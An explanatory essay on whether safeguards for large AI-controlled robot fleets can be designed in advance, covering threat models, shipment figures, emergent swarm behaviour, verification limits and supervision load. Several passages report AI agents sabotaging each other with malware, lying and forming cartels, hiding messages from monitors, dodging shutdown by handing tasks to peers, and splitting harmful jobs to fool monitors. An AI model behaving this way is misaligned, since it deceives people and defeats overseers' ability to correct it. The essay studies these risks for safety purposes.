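# Can safeguards against an army of AI-controlled robots be designed in advance?

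## What would an army of AI-controlled robots be, and how could one become dangerous?

An army of AI-controlled robots would be a large group of physical machines that are controlled by AI and can act together. It could include humanoids (robots with a head, arms and usually two legs), drones, driverless vehicles and armed ground machines, as well as civilian robots if somebody could use large numbers of them for violence. Thousands of drones already fly in war, while humanoid soldiers are still in small trials. That gap is the reason for asking whether people can design safeguards before the larger forces exist.

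Many robots become a single problem when they share software, an operator or a communication network, because they can then act or fail together. A set of robots like this is called a fleet. Ten thousand robot lawnmowers that would otherwise be separate small hazards become a fleet if they are all connected to one update server.

### The parts of a fleet

A fleet has five parts. The first is the robots' bodies, whose frames, motors, sensors and batteries determine how fast, how strongly and for how long each robot can act. The second is the onboard computer, which reads the sensors and drives the motors. The third is the controller, the software that decides what the robot does. It is often a large learned model, and it can run on the onboard computer or, if it is too large, on remote servers that send instructions over a wireless link. The fourth is the update channel, which the maker uses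 to replace the software on every robot. The fifth is the operator, the person, company or military unit that assigns the fleet its tasks.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, compares robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be an AI tool. Robots take years to manufacture and sell, and their hardware changes little afterwards. But a software update can put a new AI in control of them overnight, so a fleet that was harmless when people bought it may not stay harmless.

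Robot makers are now betting on controllers that combine two kinds of learned model, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Vision-language-action models turn camera images and verbal instructions into movement, and world models predict how a scene will develop. Such a controller is hard to inspect because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers wrote line by line.

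The calculations from here on use an imaginary fleet of 10,000 humanoid robots. Each weighs 70 kg, moves at up to 2 metres per second (a slow jog) and runs for two hours on a full battery. They all have the same maker, run the same AI model and have the same operator. On a single charge, a robot can travel at most 2 × 7,200 = 14,400 metres. Its kinetic energy at top speed is ½ × 70 × 2² = 140 joules, the same as that of an adult of equal weight jogging at that speed. The whole fleet's kinetic energy is 1.4 million joules, about a third of what one kilogram of TNT releases.

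Being hit by a robot is therefore a minor part of the danger. Ten thousand such robots could do roughly what ten thousand people acting on one command could do, such as block streets, enter buildings, carry fuel or explosives, or surround somebody. Spaced one metre apart, they would form a line 10 km long. Because they share one maker, one model and one operator, a single flawed update or bad order could reach all of them.

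### Four routes to danger

Such a fleet could cause harm by accident, or because an outsider hijacked it, its AI controller pursued aims of its own, or it obeyed a person who misused it. A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against another.

The most ordinary danger is an accident, in which nobody intends harm but the controller misreads a scene or a motor fails. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. At that rate, the imaginary fleet would make a million. Most would presumably be dropped cups and missed steps, but some would happen next to a child or on a staircase. Fixed limits on speed and force make many of these mistakes less harmful, whatever their cause, but encryption does not help with them.

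Encryption is an important defence against hijacking, in which an outsider takes control through the update channel, the wireless link or a captured robot. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* names captured robots and hacked communications as risks for the military humanoids now being tested. A more reliable controller does not protect against hijacking, because the hijacker benefits from its reliability.

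A robot army could become dangerous without an intruder if the AI controlling it pursued aims that nobody gave it. Training could produce a model whose goal matches its makers' wishes in every test but diverges from them later. Defences against outsiders would not detect this, because the model would send its commands over the proper channels with the proper keys. Protection therefore has to work without the controller's cooperation, for instance through a separate device that cuts the motors above a set speed. For robots, this danger is still conjecture because it assumes more capable AI than today's machines carry, whereas accidents and hacking are familiar from other computer-controlled equipment.

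Obedient robots are dangerous when their rightful operator orders something wrong, even if they work as their makers intended and nobody has hacked them. Greater reliability and tighter security increase this danger because they leave fewer ways for the order to fail. The useful safeguard here is a rule about who may command the fleet and who may refuse.

### RAND's account of the threat

Vermeer and colleagues are mostly concerned with hijacking. They note that more than 300 million people used AI tools every month in 2024 and that there are already millions of robots of all kinds. Both totals are far larger than the civilian and military workforce of the US federal government. They call a hijacked robot an insider threat because it is already inside the home, office or port that it attacks.

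The harm they describe grows with the attacker's capabilities. An individual might use somebody else's robot to stalk, extort or assault with little risk of being identified, perhaps with the help of an AI agent that hijacks robots for hire. Organised groups might run campaigns of assaults. A hostile state or a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) might coordinate attacks at scale. An AGI is an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and a misaligned one works towards the wrong ends. In their example, robots, ground vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by delivering explosives to hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks. Driverless vehicles block the highways against emergency services, and autonomous locomotives block the railways. The attack would endanger a million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of the country's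 container shipping capacity.

This leads to their central claim, that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The claim describes a possibility that depends on several conditions. AGI has to exist, and the authors note that experts disagree on when it will. The robots in their worst case are mobile, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run AGI. Millions of them also have to share one update channel, or one weakness common to many makers' robots.

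Onboard computing power may matter less than Vermeer and colleagues suggest, since a robot with a good wireless link can take its instructions from a remote model. It is harder to meet the condition that a single update reach "millions" of robots. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had built 20,000 of them by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). An update through AgiBot's channel could therefore have reached at most 20,000 humanoids, and fewer if some were switched off or out of service. There are not yet millions of humanoids to update. The figure is more plausible if one also counts cars, drones and household machines, as Vermeer and colleagues do, though those have no hands.

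They think that the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings, and that established security practice would contain much of the danger if people applied it properly. They also favour limits on what robots can physically do, because a hijacker cannot misuse a capability that the robot lacks. They argue for acting soon because the design of robots and their AI control is still new enough to change cheaply, whereas engineers added network connections to many older industrial systems long after building them.

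### How many robots there are

The most common robots, industrial robots, are the least like an army. About 5 million are in use, the largest share in China, and Rachman and colleagues describe them as single-purpose units that repeatedly paint cars or assemble circuit boards. A software update can't give a welding arm the ability to move around. Vermeer and colleagues cite a forecast by the market-research firm ABI Research of 2.8 million mobile robot shipments by 2030.

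Discussions of humanoid numbers often start from about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and about 82,000 projected for 2026. Rachman and colleagues give both figures, citing a press release from the research firm Yano Research for the projection. The 2024 figure looks about right. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts production at fewer than 2,000 in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025. Real-world use grew by only 10% over the same period, because most of the new machines went into research, data collection and similar uses.

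Counts for 2026 are higher again. Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, recorded over 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). The third quarter added more than 16,000, bringing the total since January above 38,000 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). Smart Analytics Global, however, counted 19,100 for the first half (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The counts may differ partly because the firms define humanoids differently. The Chinese maker Unitree objects to counting machines that have a human torso on wheels, according to El Diario Web.

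Forecasts for all of 2026 vary much more than the counts do, from Berg Insight's 16,000, as reported by the electronics trade site I-Connect007, to Yano's 82,000. We can check these forecasts against Counterpoint's running total.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2026 | Reported by | Shipments needed from October to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg Insight | 16,000 | I-Connect007 | none; the first half alone exceeded it |
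| Counterpoint Research | over 50,000 | The Standard | about 12,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 60,000 | WAM | about 22,000 |
| Yano Research | about 82,000 | Rachman and colleagues | about 44,000 |

To reach 82,000, makers would have to ship nearly three times as many humanoids in the last quarter as in the one before. That is unlikely unless Yano counts machines that Counterpoint leaves out. Other forecasts have been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) put annual shipments at 38,000 in 2030, but the industry passed that level in the first nine months of 2026. Such errors are a reason to be cautious about the longer projections of half a million a year by 2030 from Smart Analytics Global and 26 million by 2040 from Berg Insight.

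Few of these machines do anything like a soldier's work. According to El Diario Web, entertainment took 33.6% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, data production and research 27%, and manufacturing 12.8%. But the size of the imaginary fleet is no longer far-fetched, since AgiBot has already built twice that many robots. By the end of 2026, the company expected to have about 1,000 robots at one customer, the Chimelong theme parks, according to IT之家, which is a tenth of the imaginary fleet.

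### Robots in war, and Pathak's objection

In a footnote, Vermeer and colleagues exclude robots that an adversary nation builds and deploys in warfare. Their table of attackers lists hostile states, organised groups and individuals, but not governments that turn their own machines on people. Yet the word "army" applies literally to military forces, and makers intend military robots to carry weapons.

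Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), The Independent (Uganda)'s reprint of TIME magazine reporting. Some Ukrainian quadcopters can attack without a human decision once jamming cuts the radio link to their operators. In late January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot, in effect a small tank.

Humanoid robots have done much less. In February 2026 Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine, where they did logistics work. The OECD's AI incident monitor, in its entry *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026), classes the trial as a hazard because testing such robots in a conflict zone could plausibly lead to injury or disruption, though nobody had reported any harm. The results were modest, according to Militarnyi's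 *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, and Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* cites battery life as an obstacle to wide deployment. The company also holds US research contracts worth $24 million for inspection, logistics and weapons handling. Current Pentagon protocols require human approval before an automated system engages a target, and Foundation says it intends the same for Phantom.

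Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* reports that the company aims to produce at least 40,000 units a year by the end of 2027. As of September 2026, it had rolled out around ten, according to its chief executive in Tangermann (2026), *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*.

That chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, expects humanoids to be tested as weapons in 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). He does not think people should fear an AI taking control of them. He told Euronews that an AI set on destroying humanity would use drones or nuclear weapons rather than send 100,000 humanoids. He also argues, according to Antena 3's *Roboții umanoizi vor înlocui soldați pe front mai repede decât ne-am aștepta*, that a bomb causes mass destruction far more cheaply than a group of humanoids. He sees a nearer danger in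 "AI terrorism", by which he means people using openly available models for cyberattacks, disinformation or attacks with consumer drones.

Pathak is probably right about mass destruction. The imaginary fleet would have a range of 14 km and kinetic energy equal to a third of a kilogram of TNT, so it would be very poorly suited to killing a population. Pathak has an interest in this conclusion because he sells humanoids to armed forces, but the arithmetic does not depend on his motives.

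The objection, however, applies only to an AI pursuing extermination as its own aim. Humanoids might be quite useful to an AI trying to guard a building, seize equipment or keep people away from a switch. Pathak himself praises their precision. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark that Tangermann quotes, that they could walk into a building and go directly to the target instead of destroying it with a bomb. He has also said that 100,000 working robots in American hands would "end a lot of wars before they start". If robots can deter an army, their commander could also order them to coerce a population.

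The argument also does not apply to accidents, in which nobody chooses a weapon, and it applies only weakly to hijacking. A hijacker does not compare the prices of humanoids and bombs, because someone else has already bought the robots and put them where people live. Drones, which Pathak thinks a hostile AI would be more likely to use, are also robots. If he is right, the concern shifts from humanoids to drones, which are already far more numerous.

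## Why does testing one robot not tell us what thousands will do together?

The estimate of a million mistakes a day for the imaginary fleet came from multiplying one robot's mistakes by 10,000. This is valid only if a robot behaves the same among thousands of others as it does alone. A test on one robot can't check that, because there are no other robots for it to react to.

### The number of possible situations

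A fleet of n robots contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. The imaginary fleet of 10,000 therefore contains 49,995,000 pairs, and testing each pair for one minute would take 95 years. It also contains about 167 billion groups of three.

A fleet can be in far more situations than a single robot can. If each of 10,000 robots can be in only ten states, such as walking, lifting, charging or standing still, then the fleet has 10^10,000 possible joint states, a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. Each joint state is a complete list of what every robot is doing. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^26.

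These numbers rule out exhaustive testing, but a fleet may still be predictable. A litre of air contains far more molecules than the fleet has robots, and engineers still predict its pressure accurately because the differences between molecules average out. Most pairs of robots in a large fleet would also never meet. The fleet's predictability depends on whether small differences between robots cancel out or build on each other.

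### Feedback and thresholds

Differences can build up when machines adapt to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would change its own price once and stop, so a test of one program would have found nothing wrong.

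Robots can lock into a pattern that nobody wanted, for example when two meet in a doorway and keep stepping aside in the same direction. They can also react to each other faster than a supervisor can follow, as automated traders did in the 2010 Flash Crash. Unlike prices, though, robots' movements can't escalate without limit, because their motors and batteries constrain them.

A fleet's behaviour can also change abruptly at a threshold. A fault, such as a corrupted map or a malicious instruction, can pass from robot to robot. The branching ratio, R, is the average number of other robots that each affected robot passes it to. The first robot passes the fault to R others, those pass it to R² more, and the average total is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. If R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1−R), so one fault affects 2 robots on average at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. If R is above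 1, the sum grows without limit and the fault can spread through the fleet. At R = 2, thirteen rounds of transmission give a total of 16,383, more robots than the imaginary fleet has.

The branching ratio, R, depends on the fleet as well as on the robot, and is zero for a robot alone in a laboratory. Suppose a faulty robot passes on its fault in 1% of encounters and meets 40 others before somebody repairs it. Then R is 0.4, and one fault affects fewer than two robots on average. If the operator packs the robots more densely, so that each meets 150 others in the same time, R rises to 1.5 even though the hardware and software are unchanged.

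Even a test at full density could mislead. If each affected robot passes the fault to an average of 1.1 others, and that number follows a Poisson distribution, about 82% of faults that start in one robot die out by chance. A tester who introduced one fault and watched it disappear would probably conclude, wrongly, that the fleet was safe.

Researchers have produced this kind of spread among software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Gu and others in which one doctored image could compromise up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, for instance, reaching 10,000 agents takes 14 steps and reaching a million takes 20. The attackers designed the image to spread,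 so the result is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary fault.

Ordinary errors can accumulate too. Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Robots that passed orders along in their own words might distort them similarly, but forwarding the original text would avoid the problem.

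### A swarm with three rules

Some group behaviour appears in no single member and arises only from the interaction. This is emergent behaviour, and a simulated swarm described by Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, is simple enough to give in full. Every robot follows the same rules:

1. Drive forward at a constant speed.
2. Watch a cone-shaped area ahead, of fixed range and angle, and register only whether it contains at least one other robot.
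3. If it does, turn one way at the maximum turning rate. If it doesn't, turn the other way at the same rate.

The robots have no memory, no leader and no way to send messages. They have no rule about rings, but with suitable values for the range, angle and turning rate, they form a single ring and drive round it together, which researchers call milling. A robot on its own never detects another one, so it always turns the same way and traces a small circle whose radius is its speed divided by its turning rate. Testing that robot for a year would show only the small circle.

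The length of a group test also matters. Vega and Nowzari measure how circular a formation is. They take the difference between the farthest and nearest robots' distances from the centre and divide it by the nearer distance, so a perfect ring scores zero. In a simulated run that started from random positions, the ring took about 100 seconds to appear, so a one-minute test would have missed it.

Researchers disagree on whether emergence lies in the system or in the observer's description of it. Vega and Nowzari think it depends on what the observer knows. They imagine six objects moving evenly round a circle. If the objects are fixed to a turning disc, there is really only one object and no emergence. Vega and Nowzari call the emergence nominal if the objects are separate but follow set paths, and weak if they steer by reacting to each other. The movements look the same in all three cases.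 They also report the opposing view, that a group property is emergent if it is new in kind compared with the parts, regardless of what anyone knows or whether it surprises them.

For safety, the dispute is partly about words, since the ring of robots would hit a bystander under either definition. But Vega and Nowzari are right that footage of a fleet doesn't show what produces its movements. The drones in a light show follow a plan that an inspector can read in advance. If robots react to each other, the inspector has to simulate them instead, which requires knowing how each one responds. The milling robots follow three rules that the inspector can read, but a large learned controller has no such list.

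Emergent behaviour can still be predictable when engineers design for it. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a swarm somewhat as engineers model air, using the density of robots at each place. That density changes as robots move towards a goal, spread out from crowded areas or switch between roles such as searching and returning. A neural network adjusts the strength of these effects within fixed bounds, and the model converts the result into a velocity for each robot. Simulated swarms and small wheeled E-puck robots used this method to forage, change formation in narrow spaces and carry out search-and-rescue tasks.

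These proof-of-concept trials depended on restricting what the neural network could command. Jin and colleagues point out that controllers that learn purely from data are not guaranteed to remain stable when the swarm's density or surroundings change. A humanoid fleet run by a general-purpose model would be more like those controllers than the restricted ones in the trials.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

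The milling robots have no goals. For machines that do, Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a worse outcome than necessary. In collusion, agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete or check each other.

In a driving experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US convention, and another to pull over to the left, which they described as the Indian convention. Another model described each traffic scene to both. The two trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Each convention works if everybody follows it, so testing either model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem.

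The researchers chose conventions that clash, so the 77.5% failure rate illustrates how miscoordination arises but doesn't estimate how often it would occur. The robots in the imaginary fleet all run the same model, so they would normally share one convention. They could still miscoordinate halfway through an update that changed the convention, when 5,000 robots on the old version and 5,000 on the new one would form 25 million mismatched pairs.

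The evidence on conflict comes from GovSim, a set of resource-sharing games in which Piatti and others had 15 language models fish from a shared lake, graze animals on common land or manage industrial pollution. If the players took too much, the resource collapsed. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the best models prevented this in only 54% of cases. Related work on such dilemmas suggests this happens because players often respond to one greedy player by taking more themselves. Robots that need recharging every two hours could compete for too few charging stations in the same way. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 54% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

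Collusion has appeared outside the laboratory. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and a study by Assad and others found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. The programs probably learned not to undercut each other, although nobody had told them to collude. In a fleet, similar tacit collusion would be most harmful between robots that are supposed to report each other's faults.

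Language models can also conceal their cooperation. Motwani and others asked one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode, while an equally capable model looked for hidden messages. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, without training for the task. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do it on their own.

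Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination. But conflict and collusion could worsen as AI improves, because they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. More capable controllers would therefore not necessarily make a fleet safer.

### Experiments with groups of agents since 2025

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that individually safe agents often do not make a safe group. He works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which are each corrigible, meaning that they accept human correction or shutdown, can be incorrigible as a group. This could happen if every robot obeyed a stop command but first handed its task to a neighbour. Each robot would pass its own shutdown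 test, but the task would carry on.

Anderson also reports that Shen and others found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone. Makins and others found that a monitor that follows one agent at a time fails when an attacker divides a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. If one robot carried a can of petrol to a doorway and another later brought a lighter, each could look innocent to such a monitor.

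Small differences in instructions can start a conflict. The AI company Anthropic placed agents in a shared software project and told them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. In a separate simulation of competing vending-machine businesses, Anthropic's model Claude lied and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this to training meant to prepare the model for business and for hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it removed that training from a later model. Anthropic could correct the problem but needed a group test to find it.

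Other results are more reassuring. Anthropic found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones with the same amount of computation, so a group isn't automatically more capable than its members. Papadopoulos and others found that the risk of misaligned ideas spreading between agents is currently easy to mitigate. But Anderson suspects that it is hard to simulate realistically how such ideas spread. He points to the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

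All of these agents were software, but the findings also apply to the decisions of a robot fleet if its controllers, which are software too, exchange messages freely. The robots themselves are more limited, since a robot can't copy itself and takes minutes to cross a district that a message crosses in milliseconds.

### What no program can verify

A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody has tested. Engineers already verify some critical software this way, including train-scheduling systems. But these proofs have limits, some of which apply to groups in particular.

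The basic limit is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses this result to argue that nobody can build a perfect harm detector.

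1. Suppose that a program called Harm could examine any program and input and always determine correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the new program. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, Harm can't exist.

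Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack, such as "never harms a human" or "accepts only one password". No program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. Even small programs can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

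The paper's conclusion about containment is narrower than its title suggests. It defines containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, so the proof rules out a detector that is always right about which programs are harmful. It doesn't rule out a safeguard that also blocks many harmless actions, such as a device that stops a robot whenever it exceeds walking pace.

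For a fixed number of machines with finitely many states each, an exhaustive search can in principle settle most questions, as *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) explains. For the imaginary fleet, this search would have to cover 10^10,000 joint states, which is impossible in practice. A single proof that holds for any number of robots would avoid the search, but *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) showed that no general method can supply one, even if every machine is finite and simple. If each machine stores one cell of a computer's memory, an unlimited number of machines can run any program, so a general method would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

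Correct behaviour in a small group of machines sometimes guarantees correct behaviour in every larger group. The group size at which this holds is called a cut-off. Identical machines that pass a single token round a ring have a cut-off for a broad class of properties, according to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024).

But cut-offs can be too large to use. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which no machine can reach a certain state unless the group has at least 16 members. If that state were dangerous, no test with fewer than 16 machines would reveal the danger. When machines can broadcast to all the others at once, as robots in a fleet might, the cut-off can grow faster than any tower of exponentials as each machine becomes more complex.

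### The reply, and why large learned models escape it

These results concern all possible programs, but engineers can choose which programs to build. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this point in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They propose starting from a few components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them provably have those properties.

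Design choices of this kind can also make groups of robots easier to verify. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, studied simple robots that move between positions on a ring of any size. They found that safety is undecidable if the robots move at independent times but decidable if they all move in step. An engineer who makes the robots move in step loses some flexibility but may be able to prove that they are safe.

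Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected this reply for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They argue that a machine meant to solve problems such as epidemics or climate change needs general programs and takes the whole state of the world as its input, so nobody could restrict it enough to verify it. This argument is plausible for such an AI, but weaker for robots that deliver parcels or guard a warehouse, because their owners could accept a narrower machine.

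However, robot makers are moving towards large learned controllers. A basic feed-forward neural network, in which data pass once from input to output, always finishes its calculation. Its behaviour is therefore decidable, since one could try every input. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80, about 10^24, as a practical limit on how many can be checked. Even a black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 80,000 bits and so about 10^24,000 possible values. One can group inputs that the network treats alike and check each group at once, but in large networks there are too many groups as well.

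A robot also runs its network in a loop. Each output moves the robot, which changes what the camera sees, and the new image becomes the next input. Melo and colleagues show that such a loop can remove the guarantee that the system ever finishes, which can make its behaviour undecidable. They restore the guarantee by forcing a stop after a fixed number of steps. A battery similarly limits the number of steps between charges. At 50 decisions a second, a robot makes 360,000 decisions in two hours. With only ten options each time, there are 10^360,000 possible sequences for one robot operating alone.

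Finally, a proof needs an exact statement of what it must prove. "Never exceed 2 metres per second" is exact, but "never harm a bystander" would require a formula that distinguishes harm from help in any scene the cameras might record. Melo and colleagues regard defining such a judgement as the main practical difficulty. Vision-language-action models present all of these obstacles because they take huge inputs, run in continual loops and perform tasks that people specify in ordinary language. Today's methods could verify a small device that limits the robot's speed long before they could verify the model that controls where it walks.

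## Why is a coordinated fleet harder to govern than a single machine?

The imaginary fleet would need supervision even if engineers could predict all of its robots' movements. Governing a machine means noticing what it is doing, deciding whether that is acceptable, and correcting it in time if it isn't. The owner of one robot can do this by standing next to it, but the operator of 10,000 has to do it from a distance with a limited staff, and all the robots may need attention at once.

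Emergent behaviour makes a fleet harder to govern, but a fleet would be hard to govern even without it. A fleet can get out of control even when every robot does exactly what its makers designed it to do.

### Three ways of acting together

Robots can act together because a commander directs them, because they send each other messages, or because they run the same model and react alike.

Under central command, a person or a server sends orders to the whole fleet. The orders exist in one place, so anybody who can read them knows what the robots are about to do. Anybody who can change them can redirect 10,000 robots, whether to prevent harm or cause it.

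Robots that exchange messages don't need a commander. One robot might find a street blocked and tell its neighbours, which then divide the remaining routes among themselves. The supervisor has no single order to read or cancel, only a large number of messages between robots. If each robot in the imaginary fleet sent one message a minute, the fleet would send 14.4 million a day. A person reading one every five seconds for eight hours would read 5,760, so reading them all would take 2,500 people.

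Robots running identical models can make the same decision without communicating. Suppose the fleet's model makes a robot leave a building whenever it hears a fire alarm, and also misclassifies the city's emergency siren as one. When the city tests its sirens at noon, thousands of robots walk into the street. This would look coordinated, but there would be no order to cancel or messages to intercept. Jamming the network would not prevent it, and would stop the operator from correcting the robots.

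An operator could reduce this danger by using several different models. But robots trained on different conventions can get in each other's way, as the two driving models did with emergency vehicles.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one fault, such as a bad update or a lost server, that disables or misdirects many robots at once. For a fleet, a small risk of such a failure can matter more than a much larger risk of robots failing separately.

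Suppose each robot in a fleet of 10,000 has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day. If failures are independent, about ten robots fail each day, and the operator can plan for that with spare machines and a repair crew. More than 30 would fail on the same day less than once in 30,000 years. The probability that all 10,000 fail on the same day is 0.001^10,000, or 1 in 10^30,000.

Now suppose 1% of each robot's risk comes from a cause they all share. That cause occurs with a probability of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a day, so the whole fleet fails about once every 100,000 days, or 274 years. If 10% of the risk is shared, the whole fleet fails about once every 27 years.

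| Share of risk in common | Whole fleet fails about once in | Chance of this within five years | Chance that two given robots both fail on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | effectively never | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 274 years | 2% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 27 years | 17% | 1 in 9,900 |

A single robot fails once in 1,000 days on average in all three cases, so tests on one robot can't show how much of the risk is shared. The fleet's daily records would not help much either. With 1% of the risk shared, the operator would see an average of 9.9 failures a day instead of 10, until the day the whole fleet failed at once.

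The last column matters if one robot is supposed to take over when another fails. If failures were independent, adding a third robot would cut the chance of losing them all from one in a million to one in a billion. If 1% of the risk is shared, that chance can't fall below one in 100,000, however many robots the operator adds. Robots with the same maker, model and update server are therefore poor backups for each other.

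These figures assume that the shared fault reaches every robot and is equally likely every day. An operator who sends updates to a few robots first would do better. But if there were 100 such fleets, each with its own shared fault, the average time between complete fleet failures would fall from 274 years to 2.7 years.

### Twenty supervisors and 10,000 requests

A robot that is unsure what to do can stop and ask a person. Suppose 20 people supervise the imaginary fleet and each needs two minutes to answer a request. Together they can answer ten a minute, or 600 an hour. If each robot asks for help once a day, at random times, about 417 requests arrive each hour and the team can keep up. Even 100 requests at once would take only ten minutes to answer.

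If all 10,000 robots asked at once, the team would take about 17 hours to clear the queue. The average wait would be over eight hours, but the robots' batteries last only two hours in use. If waiting drained the batteries as fast as working, the team would reach 1,200 robots in time and the other 8,800 would run out of power.

Hiring for the worst case would be expensive. Answering 10,000 requests in ten minutes would take 2,000 supervisors, while an ordinary day needs only about 14. Operators will therefore probably staff for ordinary days. That works as long as the robots need help at different times, which is least likely in an emergency.

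### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. This created a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion.

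Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to California's regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of those stops, the car later drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or other people's driving. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both put the number of stalled robotaxis above 1,500, apparently because they counted stops as cars.

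Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked during smaller outages. A cautious rule that made sense for one car helped block streets when hundreds of cars followed it at the same time.

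The following February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, compared with one supervisor for every 500 robots in the imaginary fleet. Waymo's assistants answer requests but don't continuously monitor the cars.

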